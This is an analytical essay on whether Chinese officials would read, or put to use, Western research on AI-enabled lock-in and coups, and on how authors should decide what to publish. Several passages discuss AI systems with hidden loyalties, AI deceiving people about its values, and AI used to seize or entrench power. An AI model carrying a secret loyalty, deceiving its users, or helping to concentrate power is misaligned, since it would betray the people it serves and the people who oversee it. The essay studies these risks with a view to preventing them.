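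The best-known weakness of AI censorship is the "authoritarian data problem", which *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) explains for a general audience. Censorship software learns from examples of what people say. When a government punishes dissent, people say less or switch to puns and coded language. This leaves fewer clear examples to train on, so the software becomes worse at telling dissent from ordinary conversation. Posts from foreign platforms can fill only part of the gap, because people there write differently. According to Law, this is one reason Chinese companies still employ human censors to decide doubtful cases.

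People who run these censorship systems must already know most of this. Ryan and colleagues reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for online censors and found that companies were hiring people for cultural and political judgement that the software lacked. Chinese engineers have compared the work to a game of Whac-A-Mole, and they already know that users keep inventing new euphemisms, which a Carnegie paper also describes.

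Senior officials might learn more from this writing. A censor sees that the software missed a joke, but may not see that repression itself causes the shortage of examples. Suppliers and junior officials also have good reasons to report that everything works. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) describes a related danger, that AI can give an autocrat a false picture of public agreement. Taiwan's defence ministry published a Chinese translation about nine months later, so mainland officials can read the argument in Chinese.

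It is less clear what they could do with it. The obvious remedy is to punish people less for speaking, which few security officials are likely to recommend. A similar difficulty applies to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), a *Journal of Democracy* article about systems that predict who is a threat. If officials set the threshold for suspicion low, they harass many harmless people and cause resentment, but if they set it high, they miss real opponents. Anyone who has operated such a system has already had to choose a threshold. The article names the dilemma and provides a theory of it, but doesn't offer a solution.

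Both analyses may also become dated. Ryan and colleagues expect better technology to reduce the remaining need for human censors. Law concedes that nobody knows whether AI has cut the total cost of keeping order in China, but he hopes a slowing economy will make the system harder to pay for.

The security services may also read Law's article because he is an exiled Hong Kong democracy activist, and the city's police have offered a reward for information leading to his arrest. Officers who follow him would probably read it whatever its subject, and may be more interested in his advice to Chinese dissidents on foreign platforms than in the theory. He suggests that they write plainly to avoid giving censors examples of coded language.

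### Lessons from the Soviet collapse

The party's study of the Soviet collapse is a much older example of Chinese institutions examining how a government like theirs can fall. The standard English account is *China's Communist Party: Atrophy and Adaptation* (2008) by David Shambaugh, an American political scientist. He describes more than a decade of work by researchers at CASS, the Central Party School and other party and state bodies. Researchers at first tended to blame Mikhail Gorbachev and Western subversion. They later paid more attention to problems that had built up over decades, including a stagnant economy, rigid ideology, privileged officials and local party branches that had become largely inactive.

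Chinese researchers had plenty of foreign material, including Soviet leaders' memoirs and Western books in translation. Zbigniew Brzezinski's *The Grand Failure*, which predicted the end of communism, appeared in Chinese in 1989, the same year it was published in the United States. *Revolution from Above*, by David Kotz and Fred Weir, followed in 2002. Kotz and Weir argued that much of the Soviet elite abandoned socialism because it expected to do better under capitalism. Chinese authors have often cited this argument, which suited a party already worried about corruption among its own officials.

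Shambaugh connects the research to a Central Committee decision of September 2004 on the party's ability to govern. The committee warned that the party's position in power was neither inborn nor guaranteed forever, and called for better-trained officials, stronger party organisations and more consultation within the party. The leadership had therefore been thinking about how regimes survive well before anyone wrote about using AI for that purpose.

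Events seem to have influenced the party more than foreign books did. The party began this research because communist governments were falling across Eastern Europe, soon after it had faced mass protests of its own in 1989. Deng Xiaoping restarted market reforms in 1992, before most of the research existed. Different leaders also drew different lessons from the same history. Xi reportedly told officials in December 2012 that the Soviet party fell because its ideals had wavered and nobody was man enough to resist. He emphasized ideological discipline and party control of the army, and put much less emphasis on consultation. The foreign books probably gave researchers better explanations and more evidence, but leaders chose the explanation that suited what they already wanted to do.

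Foreign texts had a more direct effect in one earlier case. In late 1959, according to the memoirs of the party elder Bo Yibo, Mao Zedong had three speeches by the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles translated and circulated to senior colleagues with comments. Dulles had said he hoped communist countries would change peacefully from within, and "peaceful evolution" (和平演变) became a lasting party term for Western subversion. Mao took the speeches seriously because he thought they revealed the American government's intentions.

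## Who would read analysis of AI-enabled lock-in, and to what use

A Chinese official could read a Western paper on AI-enabled lock-in the way Mao read Dulles, as a clue to what foreigners intend, but there is no public sign that any official has read one. Searches by title and author found no Chinese article about *AGI and Lock-in*, which has been online for four years, or *AI-Enabled Coups*. Searches for the likely Chinese terms, 价值锁定 ("value lock-in"), 人工智能 政变 ("artificial intelligence" and "coup") and 权力集中 ("concentration of power"), also found none.

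The closest thing to coverage of AI-enabled lock-in is Wallstreetcn's abridged translation of Amodei's essay. It gave a large Chinese audience the basic argument that AI could keep a regime in power, but left out the main example.

### What Chinese researchers mean by lock-in

The search for "value lock-in" led to one Chinese article, *逆向价值对齐困境下人工智能治理范式重构*, by Sun Kaiqi and Wang Jue of Southeast University in Nanjing. Sun also works in the student affairs department of the university's party committee. Sun and Wang argue that efforts to give AI human values can work in reverse, so that machines change people's values. They describe three stages: AI deceives people about its values, people surrender authority to it, and it "colonises" them. In the article, the threat comes from machines, not from rulers who use them.

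Scientists at Peking University use the term "lock-in" in English. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines value lock-in as the entrenchment of biased values and beliefs across a society. AI systems learn today's opinions from human writing and repeat them to huge numbers of users, which could make those opinions harder to outgrow. The team adapted Meta's Llama 3 models to historical texts, making two models for each of nine centuries. They used the models to test whether an AI system could follow changing values, predict the next change, and avoid entrenching values when people and AI learn from each other.

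China's National Natural Science Foundation helped fund this paper by Qiu and colleagues, so the Chinese state has already funded work on a kind of lock-in. The paper lists "rights infringement" among the practices that lock-in could prolong, but it is about moral beliefs, not regimes. In the acknowledgements, the researchers thank Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, who interviewed Davidson about AI-enabled coups roughly a year later. Some of the researchers may well have come across the coups report.

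*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models this meaning of the term mathematically. It defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief in a group where people and AI learn from each other. The tipping point is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1, where N is the number of agents, and λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much the people and the AI trust each other. A group of 101 therefore passes it when λ₁λ₂ exceeds 0.01. In simulations, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth when (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, but all 15 simulations at 1.1 settled on a false belief. A scientist who knows the term from work like this may not connect it with governments.

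Luo Biliang, an agricultural economist at South China Agricultural University, comes closer to the political question in *利维坦* ("Leviathan", 2025), which traces systems of control from early farming to AI. Luo argues that people need powerful systems to deal with large dangers but fear technological power that nobody can restrain. Luo's opening example is the Hangzhou Asian Games, where organisers combined the health codes, spending records and movements of three million spectators into digital profiles. They could then spot dangerous crowding early and use coupons to draw people elsewhere.

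Luo says this was not an isolated case and wants transparent algorithms to replace "data black boxes". The essay does not discuss whether AI could make the party impossible to remove. Still, a mainland journal published it, so a Chinese author can write critically about AI and state control if the subject is civilisation in general and the example is a sports event.

### How much the silence counts

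A lack of public articles about these papers would be weak evidence that nobody has read them, because readers probably wouldn't write about them in public. Analysts who write for officials keep their reports internal, and other authors have good reason to avoid the subject. Search engines also cover WeChat poorly, so a few public posts could exist without turning up.

Finding no public article on the two papers is only weak evidence that no Chinese state institution has written an internal report on either of them. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that someone thinks before searching that there is a 50 per cent chance such a report exists. The chance of finding no public article might be 80 per cent if it exists and 95 per cent if it doesn't. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, which lowers the probability of a report from 50 per cent to 46 per cent.

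Finding no public articles on a harmless subject, such as how to test AI models, would be much stronger evidence that no internal report exists. State interest in that subject usually produces public articles too, so the chance of finding none despite an internal report might be only 20 per cent. The same calculation then lowers the probability of an internal report from 50 per cent to 17.

Finding an article would also have been more informative than finding none. On the first set of numbers, a public article is four times as likely if an internal report exists (20 per cent against 5), so finding one would raise an estimate of 50 per cent to 80. An empty search would lower an estimate of 10 per cent only to about 9. People who disagreed about Chinese interest in lock-in before the search should disagree almost as much after it.

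### Likely readers

Without direct evidence, the best guide to who would read such a paper is what each group has done with similar material. This guide is fairly reliable for journalists and academics, but much less so for the security services and the leadership.

**Technology media** want forecasts, famous names and news about American companies. *AGI and Lock-in* offers them little, because it is a long theoretical paper by people few Chinese readers know. *AI-Enabled Coups* would suit them better. The possible plotters it describes include heads of AI companies, so an account like AI Era could easily turn it into a story about Silicon Valley. Readers would then get a summary without the passages on China. Duff thinks that writers for AI Era and Synced, another big technology account, may influence key staff at China's leading AI companies as well as policymakers.

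**Safety academics** are the most likely to read a lock-in paper in full, in English, soon after publication. They mostly want research problems. On AXRP, Davidson described one that might suit them, in which an attacker hides a loyalty in an AI system, a defender tries to find it, and researchers work out how much access each side needs to win. A Chinese laboratory could study this without mentioning politics. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* is similarly easy to build on.

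Scholars of international relations would probably correct the foreign framing before using it. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, two Shanghai scholars with a state social science grant, do this with the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025). They argue that the comparison hides how differently the technologies work and encourages people to treat AI as a new Cold War in which only two countries matter, and they recommend ways of governing AI that fit the technology better. A Chinese article on lock-in might have the same structure, with "lock-in" as the foreign misconception.

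**Ministry think tanks** want material for standards, tests and industrial plans. CAICT took testing methods from Western companies' safety frameworks and might do the same with methods for detecting hidden loyalties, but it would have no obvious use for the argument about regimes. The Tsinghua institutes read more widely, and CISS could give a lock-in paper a paragraph in its bulletin. But in the collection that came out of CISS's talks in Munich, Lu, Xiao and colleagues discuss misuse of AI as something terrorists and criminal gangs do, which leaves out misuse by governments.

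**Security bodies** are harder to assess because almost nothing they write about AI for internal use is public. Judging by the Ministry of State Security's warnings, they would look first for dangers to the party's rule and for foreign interference. A lock-in paper could reach them as a machine translation in a database, or in a report from a think tank such as CICIR. Their analysts have more reason than other readers in China to read the passages on authoritarian rule, and they would not need to cut them.

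**Top leaders** would probably get two or three sentences in support of someone else's recommendation. For example, they might read that foreign experts think AI models can contain hidden loyalties, so China should not rely on foreign models in government or the army. That would fairly summarize one part of the coups report, but a leader could approve the recommendation without learning that the report is mostly about preventing anyone, including heads of state, from taking too much power.

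### Five possible uses

Authors worry most that an analysis of lock-in could serve as a guide to entrenchment. Such an analysis lists the reasons autocracies have fallen and identifies which of them AI might remove. An official planning for the long term might find the list useful even if every reason on it is familiar. 80,000 Hours says that detailed threat models, which describe step by step how someone might gain power, are easier for power-seekers to exploit than work on safeguards.

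The party has studied how governments like its own collapse for more than thirty years, and it runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems. *AGI and Lock-in* would add little to this practical knowledge, since it does not provide a design for a lasting regime. The lock-in it describes also depends on reliably obedient AI, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee, so even a party official convinced by the paper would have to wait for engineers to solve that problem.

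**Protecting the leadership** from rivals or disloyal AI systems seems a more natural use of this analysis. The coups report is largely about insiders, and the Chinese leadership, which removed nine generals in 2023, has plausibly thought about disloyal insiders. Davidson expects governments to demand strong assurances before putting AI into their armed forces once they know that AI systems can have hidden loyalties, and there is no reason Beijing would be an exception.

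Some of the remedies could serve an autocrat directly. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the coups report, warned in an interview with 80,000 Hours that checking models for hidden loyalties might prevent coups by companies but also leave companies less able to restrain the government. Another popular proposal is to train AI systems to obey the law. On AXRP, Filan objected that countries can be too stable, and that outsiders might want parts of some authoritarian states to be able to break away. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of law-following AI might lock in too much. In China the party controls lawmaking, so an AI that faithfully follows the law could help keep the party in power.

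But a leader could not adopt all of the coups report's proposals without being limited too, because they include openness and shared access. Outsiders also may not have reason to regret every such use. Few would want a general or a company boss to use AI to seize a nuclear-armed state, even if they disliked its government.

**Propaganda or rebuttal** is the use with the best precedents, because Chinese scholars have spent years answering the charge of "digital authoritarianism" with charges against the United States. The new literature would give Chinese commentators good quotations without their having to invent anything. On AXRP, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, while calling the number "very made up", and accused Elon Musk of shamelessly altering the chatbot Grok's instructions to promote Musk's own views. In 80,000 Hours' main scenario,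 a few executives gradually come to control an American project.

A careful editor might still prefer not to cover the coups report, since an article about AI and permanent rule in Washington could make readers think about Beijing. But Chinese outlets kept Amodei's warning about American surveillance, and they could just as easily present this report as being about an American problem.

**Caution about losing control of AI** is the response that Western safety researchers would most like to see. A ruler who depends on AI to stay in power has to trust it completely. 80,000 Hours notes that people who fear AI might turn on them may be less willing to use it to seize power. The same reasoning might persuade a ruling party to be slow to hand its police or army over to AI. "Loss of control" is already an acceptable subject in China. In April 2026 Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined a panel on existential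 risk from AI hosted by the American senator Bernie Sanders. Duff reports that a prominent Chinese commentary carried by several sites stressed Sanders's fears and his proposals for a treaty.

However, officials can get this warning from Hinton or Bengio without the awkward politics of lock-in papers. Even if they agree with it, they may do little in response. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a commentary from Tsinghua's CISS, Dong (2025) describes scientists and policymakers nodding gravely at Hinton's warnings in Shanghai, but argues that the apparent consensus hides a profound paradox. Lock-in papers could also encourage the wrong conclusion, because leaders who read that unreliable AI is the main obstacle to lasting rule might decide to make AI more reliable rather than use less of it.

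Any one paper will most likely go unused. Most documents in a large collection never influence anyone, and this subject has little to do with the work of most Chinese offices. But the disuse may be temporary. An analyst with a good search tool could find *AGI and Lock-in* ten years after its publication, when a leader's succession or a new military system makes the subject urgent.

These uses can also occur together. A university laboratory might build on the technical part of a paper while a propaganda journal quotes its American examples and many other offices ignore it. Only the first two uses would clearly help the party stay in power, and of those, protecting the leadership seems more likely.

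### The steps to harm

A published text can help officials entrench the regime only if four things happen: someone with influence notices it, its argument reaches officials mostly intact, they learn something new from it, and they act differently as a result. The table gives illustrative guesses at the probability of each step for a typical paper, assuming the previous steps have happened. The last column shows how the overall chance of harm changes when one guess varies across its range and the others stay fixed.

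| Step | Guess | Range | Overall chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with influence notices the text | 20% | 5–60% | 0.02–0.24% |
| The argument arrives intact | 40% | 20–80% | 0.04–0.16% |
| It tells officials something new | 10% | 1–50% | 0.008–0.4% |
| They act differently because of it | 10% | 3–30% | 0.02–0.24% |

Multiplying the four guesses gives 0.08 per cent, or about 1 in 1,250. The guess about novelty matters most because it is the most uncertain. The result changes fifty-fold across its range, compared with twelve-fold for the guess about being noticed, which is the next most uncertain.

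This depends on the ranges, but the range for novelty is so wide because novelty varies with what the author writes. A general argument that machines do not go on strike would be near the bottom, because anyone who runs a police force can work that out. A detailed and original method might be near the top. Authors can decide how much new practical detail to put in a paper, but they have little influence over who notices it or how a Chinese analyst summarises it.

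A 1-in-1,250 chance may be too large to ignore. People who write about lock-in think it could last for millions of years, and if so, even tiny changes in its probability matter a great deal. But the same view makes the benefits of publication just as large, so publishing the paper is worthwhile if it has a slightly better than 1-in-1,250 chance of preventing a comparable disaster elsewhere.

A badly garbled summary could do harm without all four steps. It could lead officials to believe that American researchers are planning how to use AI against the party. They would learn nothing about entrenchment, but might push China to build military AI faster. Distortion makes this danger worse, and leaving out technical detail would not reduce it. The wording of the paper's title and summary would matter more, because those are the parts most likely to reach officials.

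### Whether to publish

Researchers who study AI-enabled lock-in have considered how their work might be used, though mostly with readers other than the Chinese state in mind. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that nobody should publish a detailed, original handbook for an AI-enabled coup, and that public work should be more abstract. She also suggested considering what each possible reader already knows. As a non-technical researcher, she thinks she is unlikely to find a clever technical route that the head of an AI company has missed, but she might notice something that the head of state of a country with little AI had not.

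By Hadshar's test, China is a fairly reassuring case. Its government has capable engineers, long experience of surveillance and institutes for studying threats to its rule, so a general paper would be more likely to teach something to a smaller autocracy that buys its technology from abroad. The test is less reassuring about specific new ideas, because a large state that already has the people and machines could put one into practice sooner.

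Davidson agrees that publicity has downsides, but for a different reason. In a separate interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that raising awareness is not "unambiguously good" because the issue could become polarised. He advised people not to point at individuals, and said there are plenty of other reasons to support most of the safeguards. Hadshar had a similar concern when she wrote the 80,000 Hours overview. She changed its subject from AI-enabled coups to extreme power concentration, partly because that sounded more boring.

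Neither of them concludes that researchers should keep quiet. Davidson argued on AXRP that being explicit about the threat helps people think clearly, and that the field needs more detailed threat models. He said the coups report's recommendations were still very general. For example, they do not specify exactly which rules AI systems should follow. Without more detail, a company or legislature that accepts the argument will not know what to do.

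The best case for publishing is that it helps defenders more than it helps officials in Beijing. Those officials can draw on decades of experience and a large staff, while 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent AI-enabled power concentration in 2025. Defenders are scattered across companies, courts, parliaments and newspapers, and most of them will see only what is public. Davidson thinks the head of an AI company is more likely to drift towards a power grab, taking whatever step is useful next, than to plan one from the start. Someone who drifts this way doesn't need instructions, but their colleagues may stop them earlier if they know what to look for.

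The case is weaker inside China. A Chinese engineer who recognises the warning signs has fewer places to report them than an American one, and no independent court or opposition party to turn to. Chinese officials may also know less than publishers like to assume. The party knows a lot about censorship and policing, but no government has experience of running a state with AI more capable than its officials, so Western theorists could be ahead on that subject.

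Duff sees Chinese readership as an opportunity because Western authors can make Chinese developers more aware of the dangers of advanced AI without organising any outreach. Duff thinks this is worthwhile even if cooperation between the two governments proves too difficult. The argument is convincing for loss of control, since a Chinese company that understands the danger is safer for everyone. It is harder to apply to lock-in, because Chinese editors tend to remove the part about the party, and a reader who does see that part may have a personal interest in a durable regime. Western authors do have a reason to tell Chinese officials that rulers cannot safely trust AI they do not understand, since that claim is relevant to both risks.

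Publishing in full, one of three main options for authors, gives defenders the most information and lets critics find mistakes. It suits general arguments, history and most policy proposals, which contain little that is new to the party. It is a poor choice for a new technique that somebody could use immediately.

Leaving out operational detail follows from Hadshar's advice and reduces risk at the step authors control most. On the illustrative numbers, cutting the chance of telling officials something new from 50 per cent to 5 makes the text a tenth as dangerous. But readers then have to take more on trust. A company cannot build a good test for hidden loyalties if it is told only that they are possible, and a sceptic may reasonably suspect that an argument without details is flawed.

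Restricted circulation would let a small group see those details. It makes sense for a specific weakness that a known company could fix, much as security researchers report software flaws privately. It works less well as a general policy, because the people with the best claim to see a restricted paper on AI-enabled coups are heads of AI projects, government leaders and senior officers, whom Davidson and colleagues consider the most likely plotters. Secrecy would also keep the paper from journalists and independent researchers, while a capable intelligence service might obtain it anyway and take it more seriously because it was secret.

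For most work on AI-enabled lock-in, publishing the argument without operational detail therefore looks best. But safeguards, which are usually assumed to be harmless, need more scrutiny when one of the readers is a one-party state. Davidson suggests replacing "preventing secret loyalties" with the gentler phrase "system integrity", meaning that a system does what its makers say and nobody has tampered with it. Chinese officials could easily accept that phrase, but they could also decide that a system has integrity when it is loyal to the party. An author who proposes such a safeguard should therefore specify who may inspect the system and whom it must refuse to obey.
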